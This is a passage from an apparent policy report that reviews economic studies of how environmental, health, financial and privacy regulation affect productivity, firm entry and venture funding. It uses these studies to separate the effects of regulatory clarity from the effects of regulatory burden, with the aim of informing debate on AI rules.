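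National or industry-wide figures can show that productivity rose after a rule took effect even when studies of individual plants show that it fell. One reason is that national figures include firms that profit from a rule without having to obey it, such as the makers of pollution filters. Another is that countries with strict rules differ from the rest in many ways, and some of those differences may raise productivity. The explanation that matters most for small firms is that the weakest firms close. Suppose an industry has five plants with equal workforces, three of which produce 100 units per worker and two of which produce 60, for an average of 84. A new rule lowers output at every plant by 2 units per worker and forces the two weak plants to close. The industry average rises 17 percent to 98, even though each surviving plant has become less productive.

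The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises a study by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer (2017), which used an index of how strict each country's environmental policies were. Across industries in 17 countries between 1990 and 2009, the study found that tighter policy raised productivity growth in the short term in industries already among the most advanced in the world, and did not reduce it in any industry. Among individual firms, productivity growth rose only in the most productive fifth and fell in the least productive half.

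The researchers suspected that closures explained the difference. They could not observe closures directly, so they used firms' ages as a rough guide to survival and found that firms further behind the leaders were less likely to survive. Because productive firms are not always large and the calculation adjusts for the number of employees, this is better evidence that regulation drives out less productive firms than that it drives out small ones. However, the summary suggests that the winners may more often belong to multinationals.

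### Who could still enter: American cement

Most of this research concerns firms that were already in business. Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite one study that found environmental rules discourage firms from opening new plants, and another that found the rules increase investment in existing plants. The average profits of established firms do not show either effect.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, directly examined entry into the Portland cement industry. Portland cement, the binding ingredient in concrete, is heavy and cheap, so producers ship most of it less than 200 miles, and the typical regional market in the United States has only four firms.

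The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing cement plants to obtain operating permits, which the industry estimated to cost $5 million to $10 million each. New plants also had to go through a more rigorous environmental certification, which added another $5 million to $10 million. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not issue final limits on the newly regulated pollutants for 12 years, so the cost of making a ton of cement did not change. The case is unusually useful because the law raised only fixed compliance costs.

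Ryan's records cover 1980 to 1998. Fifteen plants entered the industry before the amendments and four afterwards. Closures also fell, from 51 to 6.

Firms do not publish what it costs them to enter a market, so Ryan inferred it from their behaviour:

1. Ryan estimated how likely firms were to enter, close or expand, depending on how much capacity they and their rivals had.
2. Ryan then looked for the costs of expanding and closing that would make this behaviour the most profitable choice.
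3. With those costs, Ryan simulated the future profits of a new plant in different markets.
4. Finally, Ryan calculated what entry must have cost, given how few firms entered despite those profits.

Ryan treats the sunk cost of entry, meaning the part that a firm cannot get back if it leaves, as varying from one potential entrant to the next. A firm enters if the plant is worth more than this cost. The probability of entry is then:

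P = Φ((V − μ) ÷ σ)

Here V is the value of the new plant's future profits minus the cost of building it, μ is the average sunk cost of entry, σ is its standard deviation (how widely it varies between firms), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Before 1990, μ was about $183 million and σ about $102 million. Afterwards, μ was about $223 million, a rise of 22 percent, and σ about $97 million. For a plant worth $50 million, the probability of entry fell from 9.6 percent to 3.8 percent.

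Ryan then simulated 200 years in a market of average size with two established firms and two potential entrants. The market had four firms for about 132 of those years under the old entry costs and about 78 under the new ones, and the average price of cement rose from $66.82 to $68.36 a ton. In present value, meaning the value today of all future gains and losses, cement buyers lost about $63 million and the largest established firm gained about $33 million. The market as a whole lost about $30 million. The national loss across all 27 regional markets was at least $810 million, not counting any benefit from cleaner air, which Ryan did not estimate.

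The largest firm gained far more than the $5 million to $10 million it paid for its permit. An engineer estimating compliance costs would have wrongly counted it among the losers. The actual losers were the buyers and the firms that would otherwise have built plants.

Established firms gained because they had entered before the rule. When Ryan simulated a market that started with no firms, those that entered earned about a quarter less under the new costs, since they too had to pay the higher cost of entry. This protection comes from already being in the market, not from a large firm's ability to spread a fixed cost over more sales. It would also shield a small firm already in the market, while a large company from another industry would face the same barrier as a start-up.

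The size of these effects is uncertain. The rise in entry costs is statistically significant, but the gains and losses in the simulated mature market fall just short of the usual threshold. The law covered the whole country, so Ryan had no unregulated cement plants for comparison. He instead compared the periods before and after 1990, adjusting for conditions in each market.

The estimated rise in entry costs, about $40 million, is also at least four times the industry's estimate of the extra cost of certification. Certification may have brought delays and legal risks that the industry left out of its figure. But the method would also count anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 as an entry cost.

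Part of the effect could come from a lack of clarity during the 12-year wait for the EPA's limits, rather than from the limits' stringency. Bernanke's theory predicts that a firm about to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a plant would prefer to see the final rule first. Ryan's model doesn't account for this waiting because it assumes that firms expected the rules to stay as they were, so a firm that held back would look like a firm facing higher costs. Ryan does give a reason to doubt that this part of the effect is large. Firms may have expected the final limits to cost them little, because of exemptions for existing plants or credits for cutting emissions. But exemptions for existing plants would not have helped a newcomer.

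### What Porter meant by "well designed"

Porter's claim is hard to refute because it covers only well-designed regulation, so supporters can blame any bad result on poor design. The only way around this is to measure a rule's design separately from its strictness.

Ambec and colleagues quote Porter and van der Linde as saying that a good rule lets industry choose how to comply, encourages continuous improvement instead of locking in one technology, and leaves as little room as possible for uncertainty at every stage.

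Some evidence suggests that environmental rules work better when they let firms choose how to comply. Jaffe and Palmer could not test the narrow version, because almost every American environmental rule of the time steered firms towards a particular technology, even where it formally set only a limit on emissions. Lanoie and co-authors later found that standards which set a level of performance led to more innovation than standards which prescribed a technology. Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer found that taxes, permits and other market-based policies were better for firms' productivity than direct controls. According to Ambec and colleagues, a study of 114 Swedish combustion plants found that they made large cuts in emissions at little or no cost under a charge on nitrogen oxides that Sweden introduced in 1992.

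None of these studies measured uncertainty, the principle closest to the argument about clear rules for AI. Ambec and colleagues note that few of the studies comparing countries could distinguish one type of rule from another, because they used pollution-control spending or emission levels as a proxy for stringency. The OECD index measures how strict policies are but not how officials enforce them, which firms also need to predict.

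The European carbon market met Porter's first principle by leaving firms free to choose how to cut emissions, but it failed the third because the price of a permit moved between almost nothing and €30 in the first five years. A firm deciding whether to develop a cleaner furnace could not know what the savings would be worth. Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared covered firms with uncovered ones, so they could estimate the market's effect at that unsteady price, but not how much more a steady price would have achieved.

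## Clear rules and costly rules compared in health care and finance, 2009 to 2026

Vinals Musquera and Brennen point out that regulations rarely change in isolation, but health care and finance offer better cases for separating clarity from cost than environmental rules do. American states passed different privacy laws for similar hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained its requirements for some medical devices and relaxed them for others, and the British financial regulator admitted start-ups to supervised trials in batches. Some of these changes came close to altering only clarity or only cost, though none did so entirely.

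### Hospital records

An electronic medical record lets a hospital store patient files on computers and send them to other hospitals. Only 41 percent of American hospitals had a basic system by 2005. Privacy laws could have encouraged adoption by reassuring patients, since 70 percent of people polled that year were concerned about the privacy of such records. The laws could also have discouraged adoption by making records harder to share. By 2002, about half the states had laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing medical information to outsiders without the patient's express permission.

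Miller and Tucker (2008) studied 2,910 hospitals in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, published in a journal in 2009, and estimated that privacy laws reduced adoption by 24 percent. A direct comparison of states would mislead, because those with privacy laws were larger and richer, and richer or better-educated people may want both privacy and new technology. Miller and Tucker therefore used only the differences in law that residents' concern about privacy could explain. They gauged that concern by sign-ups to a national list that blocks telemarketing calls and by opposition to national identity cards.

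The likely reason is that a record system is more useful to a hospital when its neighbours can exchange files with it. In states without a privacy law, one hospital's adoption made a neighbour about 7 percent more likely to adopt. In states with one, the effect was close to zero, and hospitals were less likely to buy software compatible with their neighbours' systems. Tucker also told Computerwoche, in *Privacy rules slow adoption of electronic medical records*, that hospitals hesitate when they must first pay for filters and access controls to meet a state's requirements.

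People who block telemarketers may also distrust electronic records and press their hospital not to buy them. If so, the law's estimated effect includes some of the effect of that distrust. Miller and Tucker found no significant effect on hospital software without network benefits, which helps to rule out a general dislike of technology. It doesn't rule out a fear that hospitals will share records, because patients with that fear have little reason to object to software that shares nothing. Deven McGraw, who directed a health privacy project, also objected that the data were old.

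Miller and Tucker's study cannot separate the effect of the laws' clarity from the effect of their stringency. They recorded only whether a state had a law, and found no significant difference between the laws they judged stronger and those they judged weaker.

### Genetic tests

Their later work compared different kinds of privacy law. In *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (2015), Miller and Tucker sorted state laws on genetic data into three groups:

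- Consent laws require a patient's informed consent before somebody performs a test or obtains genetic information.
- Anti-discrimination laws forbid employers or insurers to use the results against the patient.
- Control laws require the patient's agreement before anyone passes the data on, or make the data the patient's property.

They combined data on these laws with a national health survey from 2000, 2005 and 2010, in which 0.54 percent of 81,543 respondents had taken a genetic test for cancer risk. Consent laws lowered the testing rate by 0.45 percentage points, or 83 percent of the average rate, while control laws raised it by 0.37 points, or 69 percent. Anti-discrimination laws had no detectable effect.

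The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The published version, *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, reports the same directions, but MIT News, in *How privacy policies affect genetic testing*, swaps the two percentages, giving a rise of 83 percent and a fall of 69 percent. Only about 440 respondents had taken a test. The benefit of control laws also appears only after adjusting for consent laws, probably because many states passed both. With only three rounds of the survey, Miller and Tucker could not check whether the states had followed similar trends in earlier years. They did find that the laws had no significant effect on flu jabs or HIV tests, and that the estimated effects on genetic testing were generally larger among people at higher risk of cancer.

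Consent laws also seem to have reduced the number of hospitals that offered tests, so part of their effect came from the cost to hospitals. Control laws did not increase that number, which suggests that they worked by reassuring patients. Both kinds of law were presumably clear to hospital lawyers, but they differed in what they gave patients and what they cost hospitals.

### The first device of its kind

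The closest thing to a test of clarity alone concerns high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves and coronary stents, which need FDA approval before sale. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer under review than the next one, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. The delay cost the pioneer at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for early entrants.

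A long first review could have two causes. The FDA's staff may need time to understand an unfamiliar technology, in which case clearer rules would not help much. Or the applicant and the FDA may not know what evidence the application should contain and how the FDA should judge it. Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was. FDAnews, in *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, gives the example of defibrillators, where a new product code led to a delay even though the FDA had years of experience with the devices.

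Stern then looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published formal guidance on what applications should contain and how it would evaluate them. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, which implies a fall from about 15 months to 9. Publishing guidance does not make a device less novel, so the faster approvals point to another source of delay, which Stern calls procedural uncertainty in the conference abstract *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*.

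This is good evidence that clarity helps, but it covers only nine types of device, and the FDA chose when to publish the guidance. It may have waited until its staff had learned how to assess a device, in which case approvals might have become faster anyway. The guidance may also have reduced the evidence that firms submitted, which would make it partly a loosening of the rules.

The delay matters most to firms that cannot easily finance it. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. If such firms made up 40 percent of followers, they would make up 19 to 30 percent of pioneers. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with the FDA, since inventing a new type of device is itself expensive. But a small firm with one product has good reason to let another firm go first, because the pioneer pays to work out what the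 regulator wants and its competitors then use the answer for free.

Official documents do not always resolve regulatory uncertainty. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examines the FDA's 2007 report on its approach to nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles and structures in treatment. The researchers conclude that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to technical applications, especially on emerging topics, because business activity fell. A report that announces a regulator's interest without saying what firms must do may give them a reason to wait, as the theory of delay predicts.

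### When testing enlarges a market

A demanding test can help buyers judge a product's quality, in addition to the guidance that clear rules give sellers. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared the US and EU markets for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open blocked arteries, from 2004 to 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, often from large randomised trials, while private organisations in the EU certified only its safety.

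European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from, an average of 39 compared with 11 for American doctors, and they received the stents that reached both markets ten months earlier. The difference in choice mattered less than it appears, because the 81 percent of European products that never reached the United States made up only 23 percent of the stents that European doctors used.

They also knew less about the stents they were using. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85 percent of the FDA-approved stents, but for 20 percent of those sold only in Europe. Trials of the approved stents had 4.7 times as many patients and took about nine months longer.

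Grennan and Town could separate the value of this information from the quality of the stents because some products were on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. European doctors' use of these stents increased on average and became steadier over time. Use of stents without American trials did not change in either way. Uncertainty about the two groups was similar at first, though the stents in trials were better on average. The most likely explanation is that European doctors learned from the trials that American rules required.

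An invented example shows when a compulsory trial is worth the delay. A familiar stent is worth 10 to each patient. A new one is equally likely to be worth 14 or 8, so it is worth 11 on average, and something better will replace it after five years. If doctors use it at once, the average gain is 1 per patient each year, or 5 over the five years. After a one-year trial, doctors will use the new stent only if it is better, so the average gain is 2 a year over the remaining four years, or 8 in total. If the trial takes three years, the total gain is only 4, and patients would be better off without the trial.

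The example assumes that doctors learn nothing from using a stent. Grennan and Town found practically no such learning in Europe, where nobody systematically linked patients' later health to the stents they had received. In their model, trials at least six months longer than the EU required would have raised the total benefit to European buyers and sellers by 5 to 8 percent, while American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy. If firms and doctors could learn as much after approval as from trials, at no extra cost, the gain would be 19 percent.

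These totals depend on the model, which assumes that trials of the untested stents would have been as informative as the trials that took place. Stents also suit testing unusually well, because their quality varies, mistakes are serious and specialists read the results. The gain came from a stricter rule, since American firms had to do more than European ones. A clear rule that required no trial would not have given doctors this information.

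The EU tightened its own medical device rules in 2017 and now requires more data on high-risk devices before and after they go on sale. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, the claim that delays under the new rules reduce innovation was based until recently on manufacturers' own accounts. In a 2026 economic model, delays could reduce innovation because a device's patent term keeps running during assessment. The model estimates that three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 percent, though nobody has yet observed such a change.

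### Lighter rules for older devices

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what happens when the FDA reduces its demands on medical devices, which it puts into three classes. For Class III, the riskiest, firms generally have to submit clinical evidence, and they spend an average of $75 million. For Class II, they typically have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This costs $24 million and takes ten months. For Class I, they generally only have to register their facility. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young firms.

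The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device into a class with lighter rules. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these device types with three control groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved later. Firms could seldom predict the timing of a move. For example, the FDA took nearly ten years to reclassify soft contact lenses. But it usually announced a move one or two years in advance, so Rogers measured patents from the announcement and new products from the date the lighter rules began, which avoids much of the problem of firms reacting early.

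| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up by at least 140 percent | Up 62 percent, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600 percent | Up 72 percent |
| Established firms from other device types | Up fivefold | No effect |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No measurable effect | Down 32 percent |
| Serious injuries and deaths | Small rise, not significant | Down |

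The 600 percent rise started from a very low base. The average Class III device type had attracted one new firm every ten years, and this increased to about seven. Innovation rose most among smaller firms and firms with less FDA experience, as one would expect when a large fixed compliance cost falls. Applications to sell new products jumped at once, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that firms already had products ready that had not been worth the cost of approval, including some on sale in Europe.

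The price result is weaker than it looks in the table. Rogers had no record of device prices before 2011 and instead used the amounts that private insurers paid for outpatient procedures, but could link only 15 of the 56 relevant device types to such a procedure. The estimates have also changed since an earlier draft, in which Rogers (2023) put the price fall at 25 percent and the rise in new firms after a move to Class I at 200 percent. The direction of both results stayed the same. The entry for prices after a move to Class II comes from that draft and is based on limited data, since only three of the 12 device types in this group have a matching procedure.

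Rogers argues that injuries fell under the lighter rules because the threat of lawsuits led firms to make safer products. In the 1990s, firms that met the Class II requirements had substantial protection from lawsuits, which they lost when the FDA moved their devices to Class I. Safety improved most among large firms, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. When the FDA moved another group of devices after this protection had ended, safety did not change detectably.

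Grennan and Town found a benefit from heavier testing and Rogers found one from lighter rules, but they studied different stages of a product's life. Grennan and Town studied stents, which were new and of uncertain quality. Rogers studied device types that had been on the market long enough for the FDA to judge their risks, and the FDA picked those with relatively few injuries, so the results do not show what would happen if the FDA relaxed the rules for an average device. Rogers also finds that reclassifying a device early, while people are still discovering how it can fail, may increase both innovation and risk.

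The move from Class III to Class II probably made the rules clearer as well as lighter, because a firm could compare its device with an approved one and follow written best-practice protocols. The move to Class I is a better test of burden alone. It removed a review that cost millions but exposed firms to lawsuits, which are hardly more predictable than the review, and new firms still entered.

### Sandboxes in British finance

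A regulatory sandbox offers a firm relief from both unclear rules and costly ones. The firm can test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with guidance and sometimes without some of the usual rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first sandbox in 2015, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries. The AI Act provides for AI sandboxes.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, 2024) studied financial technology start-ups that entered Britain's regulatory sandbox. After entry, firms raised 15 percent more capital and were 50 percent more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

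The regulator chose which firms to admit, and stronger firms may have been more likely to apply. Simply comparing firms inside and outside the sandbox would therefore count some of the entrants' own quality as an effect of the sandbox. The researchers addressed this by using differences in when firms entered.

Suppose firm A enters the sandbox in 2017 and firm B in 2019. Between 2016 and 2018, A's yearly fundraising rises from £1 million to £1.5 million and B's from £1 million to £1.2 million. B has not yet entered, so its rise of £0.2 million is an estimate of how much A's fundraising would have risen without the sandbox, and the estimated effect on A is £0.3 million. The regulator eventually accepts both firms, so a difference between accepted and rejected firms cannot explain the result. But A may have applied in 2017 because it was about to launch a product and look for investors. It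 would then have raised more money that year anyway, and comparing it with a later entrant does not correct for this.

The working paper *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) gives some evidence on why the sandbox might help. The gain was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. More of the money came from first-time investors and investors outside Britain, who would have found it harder to judge the firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed the regulator's guidance less.

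Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the same scheme. They matched each sandbox firm with a start-up of the same age and industry. Sandbox firms averaged about 22 employees, compared with 11 for the matched firms, and raised capital in 17.4 percent of quarters, compared with 12.8 percent. But sandbox firms raised capital no more often after entry (16.2 percent of quarters) than before (19.6 percent), and the difference is not statistically significant. The result was similar in a comparison of only sandbox firms that entered at different times. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the scheme selected promising firms more than it improved them.

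The fundraising comparison covers only 38 of the 111 firms admitted by 2019. Its margin of error is about seven percentage points, so Hellmann and colleagues could have missed a modest gain, but a 50 percent rise from 19.6 percent, or about 10 points, would be harder to miss. They attribute part of the disagreement to a difference in method, since Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with the characteristics of the firm. Neither study settles the matter, but because a second analysis found no gain, readers should have less confidence in the 50 percent figure.

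Hellmann and colleagues also looked at start-ups that never entered the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a firm entered, more companies started up in the same industry, and after a year more raised money, possibly because the regulator's decisions set precedents. The first regulated crowdfunding platform in Britain agreed with the regulator that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same answer.

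If this effect is real, it comes from clarity, because the outsiders received no exemptions or personal guidance but could see what the regulator had accepted. Comparing sandbox firms with outsiders would also understate the benefit to the sandbox firms, since both groups gained. But the evidence is fragile. The effect is significant in only a few of the quarters tested, and the sample covers about 20 industries. The sandbox also attracted firms from industries that already had an unusually high number of fast-growing companies. Hellmann and colleagues compared each industry with itself over time, but a new opportunity could still have attracted first the sandbox firm and then its imitators.

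### The EU's crypto-asset rules

The EU adopted its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation in 2023 and applied it in full from the end of 2024. It replaced differing national rules, and in many places no rules, with a single set of requirements. Supporters of clear AI rules could hope for a similar result.

Soares (2026), in *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding*, compared funding for European crypto start-ups with funding for similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore between 2021 and mid-2025. The regulation increased quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent. Late-stage funding rose by 14 to 17 percent, while early-stage funding did not change significantly.

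This is a master's thesis from the Nova School of Business and Economics in Lisbon, so it carries less weight than the journal articles on hospitals, stents or sandboxes. It has only three places for comparison, so a single event in one of them, such as a new licensing scheme in Hong Kong, could change the result. The data also end about six months after the regulation took full effect, so much of the estimate must reflect expectations or the early stages of the law.

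The two sides of the argument about AI would explain this pattern differently. Late-stage investors put large sums into firms that are ready to expand, and may have been waiting to learn whether those firms could legally sell across the EU. But a licence is also largely a fixed compliance cost, so the gain may instead reflect protection from rivals. Early-stage funding did not fall significantly, so there is no clear sign of damage to new firms, although the funding data would not include any start-ups that the rules deterred people from founding.

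*Navigating how state policies impact the venture capital landscape*, by Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, also found a positive link between regulatory stringency and venture funding in the United States, using an index of regulatory attitudes to crypto between 2010 and 2022. In a market that starts with almost no rules, however, a stricter rule is often the first to establish what is legal. In that case, an index of stringency would also capture gains in clarity.

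### Gains from clarity and gains from lighter rules

The cases divide according to what changed for the firms.

| Case | Clarity for firms | Burden on firms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on nine device types | Higher | Probably similar | Faster approval |
| Start-ups outside the British sandbox | Higher, through precedents | Unchanged | More new firms and funding, on fragile evidence |
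| Start-ups inside the sandbox | Higher | Lower during the trial | Disputed |
| Devices moved from Class III to II | Probably higher | Much lower | More new products and firms |
| Devices moved from Class II to I | Uncertain | Lower | More new firms, lower prices |
| EU crypto-asset rules | Higher | Higher for many firms | More late-stage funding |
| FDA trials for stents | Unknown | Higher | Wider use of tested stents |
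| State privacy laws | Unknown | Higher | Less adoption, except where patients gained control |

Only Stern's guidance result and the effect on outsiders in Britain can reasonably count as gains from clarity alone. In both cases, a regulator explained how it would apply existing rules. Stern's result is the stronger of the two, but Stern measured the speed of approval, not how many more devices firms developed as a result. Rogers provides the best evidence of gains from a lighter burden, particularly for new firms, and the effects are large.

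Doctors used more of the stents that had passed a demanding test, and patients took more genetic tests when they controlled the results. These results fit neither group because buyers gained information or protection they valued, at some cost to sellers. The crypto result could be a gain from clarity, a gain for established firms from a costly rule, or both, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

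For a small firm, clarity and burden also overlap more than the table shows, because finding out what a rule requires is a fixed cost. Rogers found the largest gains among firms with little experience of the FDA, and Cornelli and colleagues found smaller gains where the chief executive already knew financial law. A large firm usually employs people who know how the regulator tends to act, while a start-up has to buy that knowledge or go without it, so published guidance may be worth more to the start-up.

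## European privacy law and venture funding, from 2018

The GDPR gives people in the EU rights over any data about them, including online identifiers, and limits how firms may use such data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and made it enforceable on 25 May 2018. As Johnson explains, a firm needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Most firms rely on consent, on a contract (a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel) or on a "legitimate interest", which the firm must weigh against people's privacy in a written assessment. Consent has to be a clear act, so a pre-ticked box does not count. People can see, correct, delete or transfer their data, and object to its use. Firms must collect no more data than they need, encrypt it, audit how they use it and report a breach within 72 hours. The law also applies to foreign firms that target people in the EU. Each member state has its own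 regulator, which can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a firm's global annual revenue, whichever is greater.

The maximum fine is 4 percent of revenue for firms with revenue above €500 million and €20 million for everyone else, which is enough to bankrupt almost any start-up. But of the 1,279 fines on a public list that Johnson consulted in September 2022, most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. An investor deciding in 2018 whether to fund a start-up could not have known that most fines would be so small.

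### The fall in deals

Venture capital gave researchers an early measure of the law's effect because commercial databases record deals as firms announce them. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) uses the difference-in-differences method to compare start-ups in 24 EU countries with American ones. Its data are deals from July 2017 to September 2018 in Crunchbase, a database of technology firms. After 25 May 2018, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. The estimated fall in the number of deals was 9 percent under a different calculation and almost 23 percent when May 2018 was left out.

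They also estimated job losses by dividing the lost funding by the amount that young start-ups raise per employee. Their range, from about 3,600 to 29,800 jobs, is too wide to be of much use. It is so wide because Crunchbase gives only a band for each firm's staff, such as 10 to 50 people, so the amount raised per employee could be anywhere between $123,000 and $1.02 million a year.

The published article, Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), added a second database and covered a much longer period, from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, gives these estimates:

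| EU start-ups or deals | Fall in monthly deals relative to the United States |
|---|---|
| All | 26.1 percent |
| Start-ups that depend more on data | About 31 percent |
| Start-ups up to three years old | 30.3 percent |
| Early-stage deals | 34 percent |

Start-ups that sell to consumers also lost more venture investment than those that sell to businesses, as one would expect if the GDPR was responsible, since consumer firms hold more personal data. The estimates were similar when Jia and colleagues compared the EU with the rest of the world instead of the United States.

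These figures measure a gap between Europe and other places, not money lost. AdExchanger interviewed Wagman for *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, which reports that total investment in EU start-ups stayed flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere rose by 50 percent. European start-ups may have missed a boom, but only if they would otherwise have shared in it. The 26 percent figure is also based on the number of deals, so a €200,000 deal counts as much as a €200 million one. People often leave this out when they repeat the figure. For example, *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, presents it as a fall in investment.

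### Two years' notice

Jia and colleagues found much smaller effects between the law's passage in 2016 and the start of enforcement in 2018. In that period, only deals for consumer start-ups fell significantly. This is odd, because the full text was already public. Venture investors usually wait years for a return, so a start-up funded in early 2017 would spend most of its life under the GDPR. If investors could have worked out the cost from the text, the fall should have begun in 2016.

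The EU set the start date and maximum fine for its privacy law in 2016, but start-ups may still have been unable to predict the cost of complying. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that a start-up could not be sure, for instance, whether it could rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent, because the courts had yet to test the question. Many start-ups also depended on larger companies' platforms, so their costs depended partly on rules that those companies announced only around May 2018. Apple began to remove apps that shared location data, Facebook told businesses that each was responsible for its own compliance, and Google's interpretation of the law left website publishers to obtain users' consent.

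The timing does not fit Bernanke's theory of delay very well, because deals mostly held up during the two uncertain years before enforcement and fell when it began in May 2018. The theory can still explain this if the uncertainty that mattered began then, as investors waited for regulators' first decisions. By the end of 2019, the decline in deals involving American investors had narrowed from as much as 26 percent to about 15 percent, as one would expect if some of the uncertainty had cleared.

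Investors may also have paid little attention to the law until it began to cost their firms money. Johnson cites surveys in which most firms admitted they were not compliant at the deadline, which suggests that many had put off the work. If so, the fall was a reaction to the law's stringency, and clearer wording would have done little to prevent it. Jia mentions both higher costs and unclear enforcement as possible causes, and the data on deals cannot show which mattered more. The data show only that publishing a law well in advance is not enough to make investors act on it early.

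Firms now face a similar wait. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed on changes to the GDPR that would simplify the rules for training AI but keep the existing definition of personal data. Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the groups in the European Parliament still held very different positions.

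### American investors

Local and foreign investors considering the same start-up face the same compliance costs, but foreign investors usually know less about how the national regulator behaves, so comparing the two gives some indication of how much uncertainty mattered. In a 2021 summary of their research, Jia, Jin and Wagman reported that, relative to the United States, EU deals fell by 22.2 percent for investors from outside the EU, 15.8 percent for investors from other EU countries, and 12.1 percent for investors from the start-up's own country.

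This is consistent with uncertainty, but foreign investors may also have retreated further because they had better alternatives at home, a possibility Jia and colleagues mention. The American market was booming in 2018, so an investor in California had less reason than one in Lisbon to stick with a complicated European deal.

The April 2025 version of the later paper covered 97,717 deals between 2014 and 2019. After enforcement began, EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent and those led by EU investors fell by about 13 percent, though the margin of error for the second figure includes zero. The researchers estimated the lost investment at $1.58 billion a year by taking 10 percent of the average monthly amount in deals with American investors and multiplying it by 24 countries and 12 months. The margin of error for the 10 percent also just includes zero, so the total is much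 less certain than it looks.

American investors' deals with data-related European start-ups fell by about 25 percent, but their deals with other European start-ups also fell, by about 15 percent. Some firms in the second group may have been quite exposed to the law, since nearly every firm holds some personal data and the researchers sorted start-ups by keywords such as "apps" or "e-commerce". Even so, a fall of about 15 percent among the less exposed firms suggests that something besides the GDPR was reducing American investment in European start-ups.

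The newest revision, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), addresses this problem with a triple-difference design. It compares industries that are more and less exposed to data rules, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the law.

Suppose that deals in data-heavy European industries fall from 100 to 70, and deals in other European industries from 100 to 85. The data-heavy industries have done worse by 15. In the United States, data-heavy industries rise from 100 to 105 while the others stay at 100, so the data-heavy ones have done better by 5. The estimated effect is then:

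(−30 − (−15)) − (5 − 0) = −20

This method removes anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a general preference for American deals, and anything that favoured data-heavy firms everywhere. But if the GDPR also reduced deals in the less exposed industries, the method subtracts part of the law's effect, so the estimate is too small.

With this design, financing rounds in exposed European industries that included American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent relative to the comparison groups. The April version's estimate for rounds with only American investors was also a fall of about 19 percent, but it used a simpler comparison and covered all industries. The two figures measure different things, but it is reassuring that the result persisted under a stricter test.

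American investors also led fewer deals and were the only investor in fewer. The lead investor usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking, so start-ups may lose advice and contacts as well as capital. The average distance between lead investors and the start-ups they funded also fell, by 14 percent in the April version. Both versions measure distance only for deals that went ahead, so the average would fall even if the only change was that investors dropped their most distant deals.

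The abstract of the revision leaves out two estimates from the April version, the $1.58 billion and a rise of 37 percentage points in the share of EU deals that American and EU investors made together. The second was almost certainly a mistake, because the coefficient in the April version implies a rise of at most about 8 points. Both figures still appear in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), which summarises the April version and discloses that the Data Catalyst Institute, a research organisation, supported Wagman and Jia.

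### Why the GDPR is hard to study

Johnson describes three difficulties that affect almost all research on the GDPR, and they affect the venture studies to different degrees.

#### Finding a comparison group

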